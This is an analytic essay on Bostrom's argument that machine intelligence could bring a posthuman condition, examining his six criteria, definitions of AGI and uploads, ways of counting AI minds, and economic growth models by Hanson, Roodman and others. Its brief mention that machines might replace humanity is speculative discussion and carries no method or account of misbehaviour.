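# Machine intelligence and the posthuman transition: the argument that it would transform the human condition

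## The posthuman condition and the argument in outline

Machine intelligence refers to artificial systems that do intellectual work, such as writing software or proving theorems. Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued that sufficiently capable systems would change human life about as deeply as language, farming or industry did. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) treated that claim as part of a larger question about which basic features of human life will change in the long run and which will stay the same. He used the term "posthuman condition" for a world in which the change has been radical, and he doubted that humanity would settle permanently into any condition short of it. Machine intelligence is one of several technologies that he thought could bring it about.

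### Four families of futures

Bostrom sorts the long-run possibilities for humanity into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. *Homo sapiens* could cease to exist by dying out without successors, or by changing so much that it became something else. Bostrom counts only the first as extinction and places the second under posthumanity.

Under recurrent collapse, world civilisation breaks down and recovers in an endless cycle. Historians have recorded only the collapse of individual societies, which is not enough, since other societies carry on. These scenarios also need a rather delicate mechanism, which must bring down every advanced civilisation that arises but never wipe out the human species.

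A plateau is a future in which technology levels off for good before human life has changed fundamentally. In one version, technology stays at about its 2007 level. Bostrom finds this implausible because it would mean humanity had reached its final state just when change was exceptionally fast. In the other version, growth continues for a while but stops before reaching the posthuman condition. This second version is the serious alternative to the argument below.

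The transition to the posthuman condition could be slow or abrupt. The singularity hypothesis is that a period of extremely rapid growth will carry humanity into that condition suddenly. People who hold this view usually add that it will happen within a few decades, but Bostrom points out that this is a separate claim.

The two middle families become less likely over longer periods, because both require civilisation to stay within a fairly narrow band. Baum and colleagues, in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), sort the futures a little differently and also conclude that the status quo is unlikely to persist into the distant future, but part of their reason is astronomical and unrelated to machines. Arguments based on such long periods show that the human condition will probably end at some point, but they don't establish what will end it, and they provide little evidence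 about the next few centuries.

Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly to mean all the "instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information" that people possess. In this sense, the know-how for making tractors is technology, but a tractor itself is capital. Language, double-entry bookkeeping and the rules for running a meeting also count as technology. This broad usage lets him place language in the same series as farming and industry. It also makes one of his starting claims, that technology accounts for most differences between modern lives and those of hunter-gatherers, close to true by definition, because the term covers nearly anything useful that one generation teaches the next. A reader who thinks of technology as devices should probably discount that claim a little. Bostrom also avoids the word "progress" because growing capabilities need not make things better. The same caution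 applies to "posthuman", since a posthuman condition could be wonderful or dreadful.

### The six criteria

Bostrom counts the world as posthuman if it has at least one of these characteristics:

1. a population greater than 1 trillion persons;
2. a life expectancy greater than 500 years;
3. a large fraction of the population with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum;
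4. near-complete control over sensory input, for the majority of people and for most of the time;
5. human psychological suffering becoming a rare occurrence;
6. any change of a magnitude or profundity comparable to that of one of the above.

Some of these criteria are much further from present conditions than others. When Bostrom wrote, about 6.6 billion people were alive and world life expectancy was 67 years. Reaching a trillion people would therefore take roughly a 150-fold increase in population, while reaching 500 years would take a bit more than a sevenfold increase in life expectancy. On a scale like IQ, where one standard deviation is 15 points, the third criterion would require a large share of people to score 30 points above the cleverest person now alive.

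The sixth criterion is looser than the others, and it is hard to apply because past changes were large too. Bostrom puts the population of 10,000 years ago at about 5 million. It has since grown more than a thousandfold, a far larger proportional increase than going from the 2007 population to a trillion. A forager who drew up a similar list might have had to call the present world posthuman. Applying "comparable" therefore requires a fixed starting point, presumably the present, and a judgement about what makes a change profound, which cannot be derived from a ratio.

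Bostrom concedes that the definition is vague and arbitrary, and asks readers to excuse this because the rest of the paper is at least as schematic. That is reasonable for a sketch, but the vagueness is more of a problem when an argument uses the definition as its endpoint, because it is hard to tell whether anyone has met a vague definition.

A world can meet at least one criterion for a posthuman condition without any change to human biology, although lives of 500 years would presumably require either such a change or people without biological bodies. The word "posthuman" is also often used in other senses. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) applied it to individuals, defining a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity, in healthspan, cognition or emotion, far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He was sympathetic there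 to the view that the word causes more confusion than clarity, and noted that Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, uses it for a completely different concept. Under Bostrom's two definitions, a trillion ordinary people would make a posthuman condition even if none of them were posthuman, and one enhanced person in perfect health at 170 would be a posthuman even if the rest of the world were unchanged.

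### Human-level machines, superintelligence and uploads

Human-level machine intelligence means machines able to do nearly every intellectual task as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence means machines far better than the best people at practically all intellectual tasks. A program that can only play Go meets neither definition, even if it beats everyone.

AI companies usually speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), but they do not all set the same thresholds for them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold for AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is much easier to reach than a skilled person's level on nearly all of them. For ASI, it requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one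 problem with the technology of 2010. The report describes the models of mid-2026 as better than people in many respects but still not general enough. Because thresholds differ, people who agree about what current systems can do may still disagree about whether "human-level" AI has arrived.

An upload is a working copy of a particular human brain, run on a computer. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, uses the more technical term "whole brain emulation" for a software model faithful enough to behave essentially as the original brain does. Bostrom describes three steps: scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan using models of how each type of neuron works, and running the result on a powerful computer. Uploads are also machine intelligence, even though nobody would have designed their minds, and their makers would not need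 to understand how a brain thinks. Bostrom leaves open whether an upload would be the same person as the original.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose that a trillion copies of an AI system are running at once and little else has changed. Does the world then have more than a trillion persons? That number is plausible. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital system exactly, including its memories. Genewein and colleagues calculate that another decade of recent trends would multiply effective computing power (the combined gain from more chips, better chips and better algorithms) about ten billion times. If all of that went into running today's systems, a hundred copies now would become a trillion, though the researchers acknowledge that larger models and research would absorb some of it.

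It is harder to decide what counts as one AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an AI agent that launches seventeen instances of itself to work on a network, and asks whether that makes one agent or seventeen. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the candidates for the mind set out by the philosopher David Chalmers: the model, or the abstract function defined by the trained weights; the hardware that runs it; the virtual instance; and the thread, a sequence of instances that handle one conversation in turn. All seventeen instances are one mind if we count models, but if we count threads, as Chalmers proposes, there could be about as many minds as conversations.

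Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids some of this by counting roles, so one model that keeps a hundred users company counts a hundred times, and by requiring only outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality. Even on that fairly generous count, the estimate is hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, well short of a trillion. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, set a stricter requirement, subjective experience, yet got a larger answer. They told 67 experts to assume that the first such mind would be an AI system created by 2040, and asked how long it would then take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity (the capacity to benefit or be harmed) of a trillion humans. The median answer was ten years. The mean was nearly 500 years, excluding everyone who answered "never". Since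 the sample also leaned towards people who think digital minds plausible or important, the ten-year figure deserves little weight.

Bostrom thinks uploads would have large practical effects whether or not they were conscious, but that the meaning and value of a largely machine-based world would depend on consciousness. That seems right, and it suggests that unless there is good reason to call the trillion copies persons, they can make the world posthuman only under the sixth criterion, through their effects on it.

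A very rich world of unaltered people is the most important case for the argument, much of which concerns economic growth. In such a world, nine billion people would each be many times richer than people are now, but would still die at ninety and think no better than their grandparents did. This world would fail the first four criteria. It might meet the fifth if money could buy an end to most psychological suffering, which is far from obvious. Wealth could in principle satisfy the sixth, since Bostrom explains that he means a level of "technological or economic development" that involves a radical change in the human condition. But by his own figures, output per head rose by some 860% over the twentieth century, to nearly ten times its starting level, and he does not treat that century as an exit from the human condition. Another tenfold rise would presumably not be enough either, and he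 does not say how large a rise would be.

Near-total virtual reality, by contrast, would qualify as posthuman on its own. If most people had almost full control over what they saw, heard and felt most of the time, they would meet the fourth criterion even if they aged and died as before. A headset would not be enough, since near-complete control presumably includes touch and pain. The criterion also does not specify who holds the control, so it would seem to cover both a person who chooses her own surroundings and a prisoner whose surroundings a government chooses. Many readers will hesitate to put such a world in the same category as one where people live for 500 years, and it is not clear that reaching it would require machine intelligence.

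Machines might also replace humanity. Bostrom allows that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster, provided that new forms of intelligent life continue what people valued. In a shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, he borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's phrase "mind children" for the artificial minds that might dominate the remoter future. But if machines destroyed humanity and then built a civilisation of trillions that cared about nothing people had cared about, whether that was extinction or posthumanity would depend on what counts as a meaningful continuation, which the six criteria do not settle. Taken literally, they would class this future as posthuman because human psychological suffering is rare in a world without humans, but Bostrom obviously did not mean that. The case shows that futures other than a plateau can have almost nothing in common.

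### Growth rates and doubling times

Much of the evidence for the argument concerns how fast the world economy grows, and writers on the subject switch freely between yearly growth rates and doubling times. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

In the shorter chapter, Bostrom reports that the world economy had grown by about 3% a year over the previous three decades. With g = 0.03, the formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.0296, or a little over 23 years. For rates this low, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same result.

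Small differences in the growth rate add up over decades. At 3% a year, the economy of 2007 would be about three and a half times as large by 2050. In the longer paper, Bostrom extends the pace of the previous half century and projects a world seven times richer by 2050, which requires growth of about 4.6% a year.

### The argument in numbered premises

The argument runs as follows.

Premise 1: A few technologies, such as language and farming, have changed the human condition in large steps.

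The second premise is that people can build machine intelligence that matches or exceeds their own, and that it would supply skilled thought, the scarcest input to further change.

Premise 3: Machine intelligence may also speed up its own improvement.

Premise 4: The whole economy would follow, and would grow much faster than it does now.

Premise 5: The result would pass at least one posthuman threshold.

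Conclusion: A lasting plateau below the posthuman condition is unlikely, unless people never build such machines or something stops the machines' development.

This argument is a reconstruction, since Bostrom never states it in this form. He mentions machine intelligence in only one sentence of his section on the plateau, where he calls it another potentially revolutionary technology and defers the discussion. His case in that section rests on long-running growth trends, a list of foreseeable technologies that gives more space to control over ageing and mood than to computers, and the difficulty of finding any cause that would permanently halt development. The argument from uploads appears in the next section, where he uses it instead to show that a sudden transition is realistic.

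Bostrom makes bolder claims in the shorter chapter. He writes that superintelligence is likely to follow swiftly once machines match the human mind in general reasoning, and that its creation would be the most momentous event in the history of the species. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a more recent version of the argument, closer to the numbered premises, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. They think this could bring much longer healthy lives and enough material abundance for everyone to live better than today's billionaires. Longer lives might meet the second criterion if they were long enough, though the abundance faces the problem of the rich but unaltered world.

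Focusing on machine intelligence makes the argument sharper than Bostrom's own, but also narrower. He holds that anyone who blames a plateau on technical difficulty has to show that barriers block every route to the posthuman condition, including biotechnology and nanotechnology. Unlike the numbered argument, his could still rely on those other routes if machine intelligence proved disappointing.

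The argument's premises also differ in importance. Premise 3 and most of premise 4 concern speed, but a plateau means that humanity never passes a posthuman threshold, so passing one after two thousand years would refute it as surely as passing one after ten. Someone who thinks self-improving machines are a fantasy can therefore reject the singularity hypothesis and keep the conclusion. Premise 1 only supplies precedents. The conclusion does depend on premise 5, because if output multiplied while people's lives stayed recognisably the same, the first four premises could all be true and humanity could still level off below every threshold. Even a sound argument against a plateau would not make posthumanity likely by itself, because extinction would remain possible, and Bostrom lists superintelligent machines among its potential causes.

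## What makes a technology revolutionary: language, farming and industry

Premise 1 is that a few technologies, such as language and farming, have changed the human condition in large steps. Whether that is true, and whether it is any guide to machine intelligence, depends on what counts as a large step.

### Inventions, general-purpose technologies and growth modes

In *Technological revolutions*, Bostrom (2007) placed these revolutions among the most important things that happen to humanity. LessWrong's entry *Technological revolution*, which draws on his essay, defines one as a dramatic change in important social structures that a new technology brings about fairly quickly. Its examples are farming, movable type, the atomic bomb and the internet.

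That list mixes changes of very different sizes. Most useful inventions improve one activity and leave the rest of life much as it was. General-purpose technologies, of which electricity is the usual example, affect many activities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) takes the term from economic history, where it means a technology that starts with a lot of room for improvement and ends up in wide use, with many applications and many effects on other industries. A change of growth mode is larger still and much rarer. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady interval, and in a new mode that interval is much shorter.

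Even electricity fell far short of starting a new growth mode. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with no visible acceleration from any single technology, even though computers spread through the economy in those years. He ranks fire, writing, computers and plastics well below whatever started farming and industry, because ordinary innovations happen within an era and don't change its growth rate. By this standard, the internet was not a revolution, and printing probably wasn't either.

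Ranking technologies by their effect on economic growth will miss some changes that most historians would call revolutionary. The atomic bomb, for example, did little for production but permanently changed relations between the great powers.

### What "transformative AI" means

The comparison with farming and industry entered the discussion of AI largely through Holden Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI. Because the definition left a great deal to judgement, he added a longer one, which AI could meet in several ways. It could do everything that human scientists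 do, without their help, to develop another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Or it could drive the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A machine could be revolutionary without having a humanlike mind or even general abilities. It could qualify by transforming a few important sciences, even if it were useless at everything else.

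The test based on jobs concerns what AI can do, whereas the short definition concerns what happens to the world. If governments forbade firms to use a system that could do most jobs, it would pass the jobs test but transform very little. Karnofsky accepts that neither definition strictly implies the other. The difference matters for the argument because "transformative AI would transform human life" is true by definition, but it is an open question whether machine intelligence, defined by its abilities, would do so.

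Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it, often because they had heard that AI would bring a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the scale it meant, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Open Philanthropy also distinguished when a change becomes more or less certain from when people feel it. By 1810 the later effects of industry may already have been close to guaranteed, though most had yet to arrive.

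Others have since altered the definition. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), published at Stanford, attributes to Karnofsky the further condition that the transition must take much less time than the agricultural or industrial one did. His 2016 wording has no such condition, and adding it means that a change must be fast as well as large to fit the term.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to reduce the confusion by distinguishing three levels of transformative change. All three require change that is practically irreversible, so that no motivated group could undo it even with the knowledge and resources to do so. Narrowly transformative AI would cause such change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in war. "Transformative AI" would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and would probably raise productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI would shift the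 basic measures of human welfare as much as farming or industry did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore matches their radical level, not the level they call "transformative AI". Two people who agree that AI will be transformative may mean changes as different in scale as the adoption of electricity and the shift from hunting and gathering to farming.

Even the radical level is lower than Bostrom's posthuman condition. The industrial revolution is one of the two models for the radical level, and the world after it is still human by his criteria.

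### What each revolution changed

Language changed how knowledge spreads. The researcher David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, points out that before language, a better way of making a handaxe may have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever thought of it. With language, the idea could reach anyone within earshot, and they could pass it on to people who had never met its inventor. Roodman dates this change to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and calls human language the first new medium of unlimited expressiveness since DNA.

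Farming increased the population without making the typical person better off. By Hanson's figures, about 10,000 protohumans had become about 4 million modern humans after two million years of hunting and gathering, and the farming population then doubled about every 900 years. According to *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), nutrition and the quality of life declined at first even as the population grew rapidly. Roots of Progress' *The Flywheel* explains that land limited the harvest, so each additional worker added less to it, and technology improved too slowly to stay ahead of births. Better crops fed more farmers, who were about as poor as their parents. Flat incomes over these millennia are therefore poor evidence that nothing was being invented, as the journalist Matthew Yglesias points out in a remark that DeLong quotes in *The False Calm Before Steam*.

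Industry changed income. Output grew faster than population for long enough that ordinary people became much richer.

Farming hardly shows up in income per head. Total output, the number of people multiplied by their average income, reflects both farming and industry, so most long-run growth studies use it. But it still captures language poorly. For 50,000 years ago there are no output figures, only population estimates, and these are very far apart in time. The series that Hanson uses has two figures from before 10,000 B.C.: ten thousand people at 2 million B.C. and half a million at 750,000 B.C. Any acceleration that language caused would fall in the 740,000-year gap after the second figure, so the series could not show it. The effect may also have come late, if language mattered mostly because it later made farming possible.

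In Hanson's account, language falls within the hunting era and does not start a growth mode of its own. He defends this view in *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias. He concedes that the data on foragers and early farmers are pretty poor, but he doubts the common view that human behaviour went through a separate revolution around 50,000 years ago. His model implies a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago. If he is right, language may not have been a distinct step. The growth record does not support counting it as one, but the case based on what language made possible still seems strong, since it is hard to imagine either farming or industry among people who could not explain things to one another.

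### Are large models more like writing or more like workers?

Some researchers accept the comparison with language but draw a more modest conclusion from it. In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. Writing and print let people use what others have learned. Markets and bureaucracies also do this, in a different way, by condensing scattered information into prices and files. On this view, a large model is a new way of summarising and reorganising what humans have already written.

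Large models could still matter a great deal if they are a much better way of pooling knowledge. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire*, estimates that the stock of useful human knowledge is perhaps a thousand times as valuable as it was in 8000 B.C. He attributes this to humanity being an "anthology intelligence", in which individuals remember little and prosper by pooling what they know. But writing and print both arrived during the farming era, and in Hanson's data neither ended it, so these precedents count against expecting a new growth mode. If large models belong with writing and print, the natural forecast is an effect on the scale of a general-purpose technology.

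The reply is that writing, print and markets leave the thinking to people, so the supply of new ideas still depends on how many people there are and how much time they have. If an AI system chooses a problem, tries out approaches, runs the tests and produces a result that was not in its training data, it has added to the stock of knowledge while using little human time. This is roughly the first clause of Karnofsky's longer definition. Chatbots first prompted the description of AI as a cultural technology, and it already fits less well for AI agents that plan and carry out a task over many steps.

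Both descriptions can be true of the same system, since human scientists also work mostly with what they have read. The two views differ on how much people must stay involved. If every useful result still needs a person to pose the question and check the answer, the models multiply human effort, as print did. Otherwise, they are more like an increase in the number of researchers, for which no earlier cultural technology provides a precedent.

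### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times) is the most explicit attempt to treat the great transitions as a pattern. The figures below come from the May 2000 revision unless another version is named.

Hanson started from DeLong's series for world output. DeLong had estimated output in the distant past from population, using a linear relation between a population's growth rate and its output per person. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures, which came from one 1960 source, with the two newer estimates described above, based on genetic and other evidence. The resulting series has 54 data points covering two million years, with world output measured as the number of people it could have supported at subsistence.

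He then fitted the series in two ways. One adds together several economies, each growing exponentially at its own constant rate. A faster-growing economy starts out tiny, stays invisible for a long time and eventually outweighs the rest. The alternative, which Hanson prefers, combines the old and the new economy, x and y, with the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The number a controls how sharp the transition is. When a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When a is large, the faster mode takes over almost at once, as it would if the new way of life replaced the old one. When a is close to zero, the old and new modes support each other and the changeover is very gradual. Economists call this formula a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form.

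| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, CES form | Became the largest part (sum / CES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. in both |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4700 B.C. / 4856 B.C. |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | 1730 / none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 1903 / A.D. 2020 |

The simple sum needs an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which matches nothing obvious in history. Hanson suspects that it only smooths the transition from farming to industry. The CES form doesn't need this mode. Its parameter *a* is 2.4 for the transition to farming, which means a sharp switch. That makes sense because farmers and foragers competed for the same land. The transition to industry was very slow, with an *a* of 0.094, perhaps because better machines made farms more productive and better farms released workers for factories.

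In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson later rounded the doubling times to about a quarter of a million years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. On these figures, growth was some 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 60 times as fast under industry as under farming.

Hanson extrapolates by assuming that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. If the present mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, as in the CES fit, and the next mode is faster by one of the ratios seen before, the economy would then double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, a two-week mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years. He admits that it is hard to see how this could happen. He also argues that the exact figure matters less than one might think, because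 an economy that doubled only every two years would still become a million times larger after twenty doublings, or forty years.

He thinks machines that replace human labour are most likely to trigger such a jump, but the extrapolation uses no information about computers.

Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time has varied considerably. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, when he announced the first version in June 1998. The May 2000 revision gives "weeks, not years". The abstract of what appears to be the October 2000 version, also titled *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, gives "days, not years", with the qualification that history suggests this only "weakly". The IEEE Spectrum article gives a week to a month. That range does not follow from the article's own rounded figures, since 15 years divided by 250 and by 60 gives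 about three weeks and three months. It presumably depends on the faster 6.3-year rate.

Much of the spread comes from the choice between the two fits. With the simple sum, the same procedure gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. The simple sum's average error is 1.8%, against 1.7% for the CES form, and such a small difference is a weak reason to prefer two weeks to four years.

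Hanson ran one check that favours the less dramatic fit, the simple sum. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. The CES form predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of the industrial mode forty years too late.

Growth since then has been slower than Hanson's model implies. When two modes contribute equally in the CES form, the economy's growth rate is the average of their separate rates. With doubling times of 909 and 6.3 years, the world economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020, and faster after that. On Roodman's figures, it took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, which is slower than the 15 years Hanson started from. The 6.3-year industrial mode, on which the two-week forecast depends, has so far not appeared.

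### The rival reading: one long acceleration

Other researchers see no separate modes, only growth that has sped up more or less continuously as the economy got bigger. The simplest version is

growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is the size of the economy or the population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times then shrink in a fixed proportion, and an endless series of them adds up to a finite number of years, so y reaches infinity on a particular date.

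In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. They jokingly gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when the population would become infinite. Population soon stopped following the curve. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the curve in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a tool, so a larger population can benefit from each discovery without dividing it up. Kremer assumed that income per person stayed near subsistence, so he could use population as a stand-in for output, and he tested the relation on data going back a million years. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution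 of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Kremer estimated B at 1.22, which means that a doubling of the population more than doubled its growth rate.

Roodman extended the idea to output and treated history as partly random. In his model, shocks such as plagues and lucky inventions affect all later growth, so the same law can produce many possible histories. In one simulated run the economy takes off before 3000 B.C., and in others it still hasn't taken off by A.D. 5000. Fitted to world output since 10,000 B.C., the model gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

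By a rough calculation, if the doubling of output that ended in 2019 took 19 years, the next should take 13 and the one after that 9. All future doublings, including these two, would take about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Most of the difference probably arises because recent growth has been below the trend he fitted. In the model, the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69.

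Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He reads the result as a sign that the economy could grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or could collapse if it undermined something it depends on. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, simulated output collapses instead of exploding.

Roodman also argues that the curve is less naive than it looks. In a standard growth model, output comes from labour, capital, skills and technology. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. With four times as much to invest, every input can then triple, and output rises ninefold. Economists usually avoid this runaway growth by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Roodman objects that this assumption produces the steady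 growth in their results.

### Too few transitions, and data built from population

Two transitions give only two speed-up ratios, which are too few to say much about the next one. Hanson gets a third by adding an earlier era, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The speed-up from that era to the hunting era is close to the other two. But he acknowledges that brain size is not economic output, and someone who wanted a different ratio could have chosen a different prehistoric quantity.

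The timing of the next transition is even less certain. In the CES version, if industry had lasted only as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets dates later this century, or early in the next, by using the brain era as the guide or by counting the doublings differently.

The continuous reading doesn't require counting transitions, but the dates it predicts have been unreliable. When Hanson fitted a simple accelerating curve to his own series, the curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Von Foerster's curve became inaccurate within a decade, when population growth began to slow. The forecasts range from 2004 to 2047, which is reason for some suspicion, although the dates are not strictly comparable because the researchers used different data and methods.

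Both readings also depend on much the same guesses about the past. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 B.C., which is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income. The population figures come largely from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their own work: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For the period before about 1800, both readings are therefore mostly studies of population, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. They would also miss any change in how people lived that did not affect the size of the population.

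Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and checking where the next observation fell among the simulated paths. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Three such results in a row suggest that industry was a break with the past, as Hanson argues, rather than a fluctuation around a smooth trend. All four observations since 1990 were low. The world economy has lately grown more slowly and steadily than a law of acceleration implies.

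This steadiness is the best evidence against expecting either pattern to continue. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, through the arrival of railways, electricity, antibiotics and computers. Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory to explain this. The usual explanation is steady population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income growth stayed steady. He concludes that the steady period could be a pause, since earlier slowdowns also ended. That is possible, though those two centuries make up most of the period with good data.

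The dispute over the shape of the curve is partly about wording. Ben Garfinkel, who criticises the continuous reading in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, defines it as the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century. Roodman objected that this fixes B at 1, whereas any value above zero means acceleration. His own estimate of 0.55 would count against Garfinkel's version but in favour of the looser claim that growth accelerated.

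Karnofsky relied on Roodman's curve in some of his later essays. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers what would follow if the curve were wrong, and thinks his conclusions would survive, though the case for them would be somewhat weaker. If history consists of distinct modes, growth has still jumped before, so another jump would have precedent. This seems right. Both readings of history make it unreasonable to treat 3% growth as a law of nature. They give much less support to any particular doubling time or date, but premise 1 doesn't depend on either.

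### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

A newer paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), finds that total factor productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, which challenges the assumption in nearly all of this work that growth is best described in percentages. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology. They usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage, so that each year's gain is larger than the last.

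If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year ever since. That was growth of 2.5% at first, 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. On this account, the slowdown in productivity growth that has long puzzled economists occurred because the yearly gain stayed the same while the level of productivity rose.

To test this, the researchers repeatedly used each model to forecast productivity ten years ahead, with data starting in 1890. They initially gave the standard, exponential model a 90% probability, but by the end of the sample in 2022, nearly all the probability had shifted to the additive model. When they repeated the test for 23 countries, the exponential model's forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. Ireland is an exception, possibly because of oddities in how its output is measured. They examined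 China separately, and the evidence there is ambiguous.

The finding is limited to productivity. Total output also grows as people accumulate capital, so output per worker can still follow an upward curve. The finding covers a little over a century, and mostly countries that were already industrial. The researchers say they can reject the strong upward curve of the exponential model, but not every weaker one.

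They find one large break, around 1930, when the yearly American gain began to rise. By 1950 it was more than three times its earlier size. Neither model could have predicted this from the earlier data. Jones and colleagues connect the rise with the large-scale use of several new technologies, and note that yearly gains also rose in industrial revolutions. Constant gains with occasional jumps look more like Hanson's steps than Roodman's curve, but the jump around 1930 was far smaller than Hanson's and is not a change of growth mode by his standard.

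Without another such break, additive growth would be much slower than most forecasts assume. American productivity in 2019 was about 2.8 times its 1947 level. Growing at a steady 0.9% a year, roughly its recent rate, it would take about 260 years to increase tenfold. If it instead rose each year by 2.5% of its 1947 level, it would take about a thousand. Productivity would never stop rising, so this would not be a plateau in Bostrom's sense, but for many generations the difference might be hard to notice.

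## Why machine intelligence is singled out among technologies

Growth history is consistent with another large step, but it does not show which technology would cause one. Premise 2 singles out machine intelligence on the assumption that it would supply skilled thought, the scarcest input to further change. Hanson reaches much the same conclusion by ruling out the alternatives.

### Ruling out the other candidates

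In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson starts by observing that complicated things such as tractors and buildings have thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one part usually improves the whole only a little. Further improvements to the same part help less and less. For example, the power of a personal computer at a given price doubled every couple of years, yet someone who mostly used a word processor barely noticed the difference between generations. Hanson thinks the same is true of whole industries.

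An improvement confined to one small sector could not change the growth rate of the whole economy. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of the economy. Hanson applies the same reasoning to radical nanotechnology, which would let people build products with atomic precision. He thinks it would do little more than lower the cost of capital used in manufacturing, which he puts at under 10% of US output.

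Human time and attention, by contrast, go into everything. About two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and Hanson attributes much of the rest indirectly to labour, since company profits largely reflect entrepreneurs' earlier efforts. He concludes that the next jump in growth is more likely to come from something that replaces human labour or greatly improves it. Hanson later complained on his blog that the magazine had printed a bolder opening than he wrote. His last draft said only that such a change "may" come and would be as dramatic as farming and industry, not more so.

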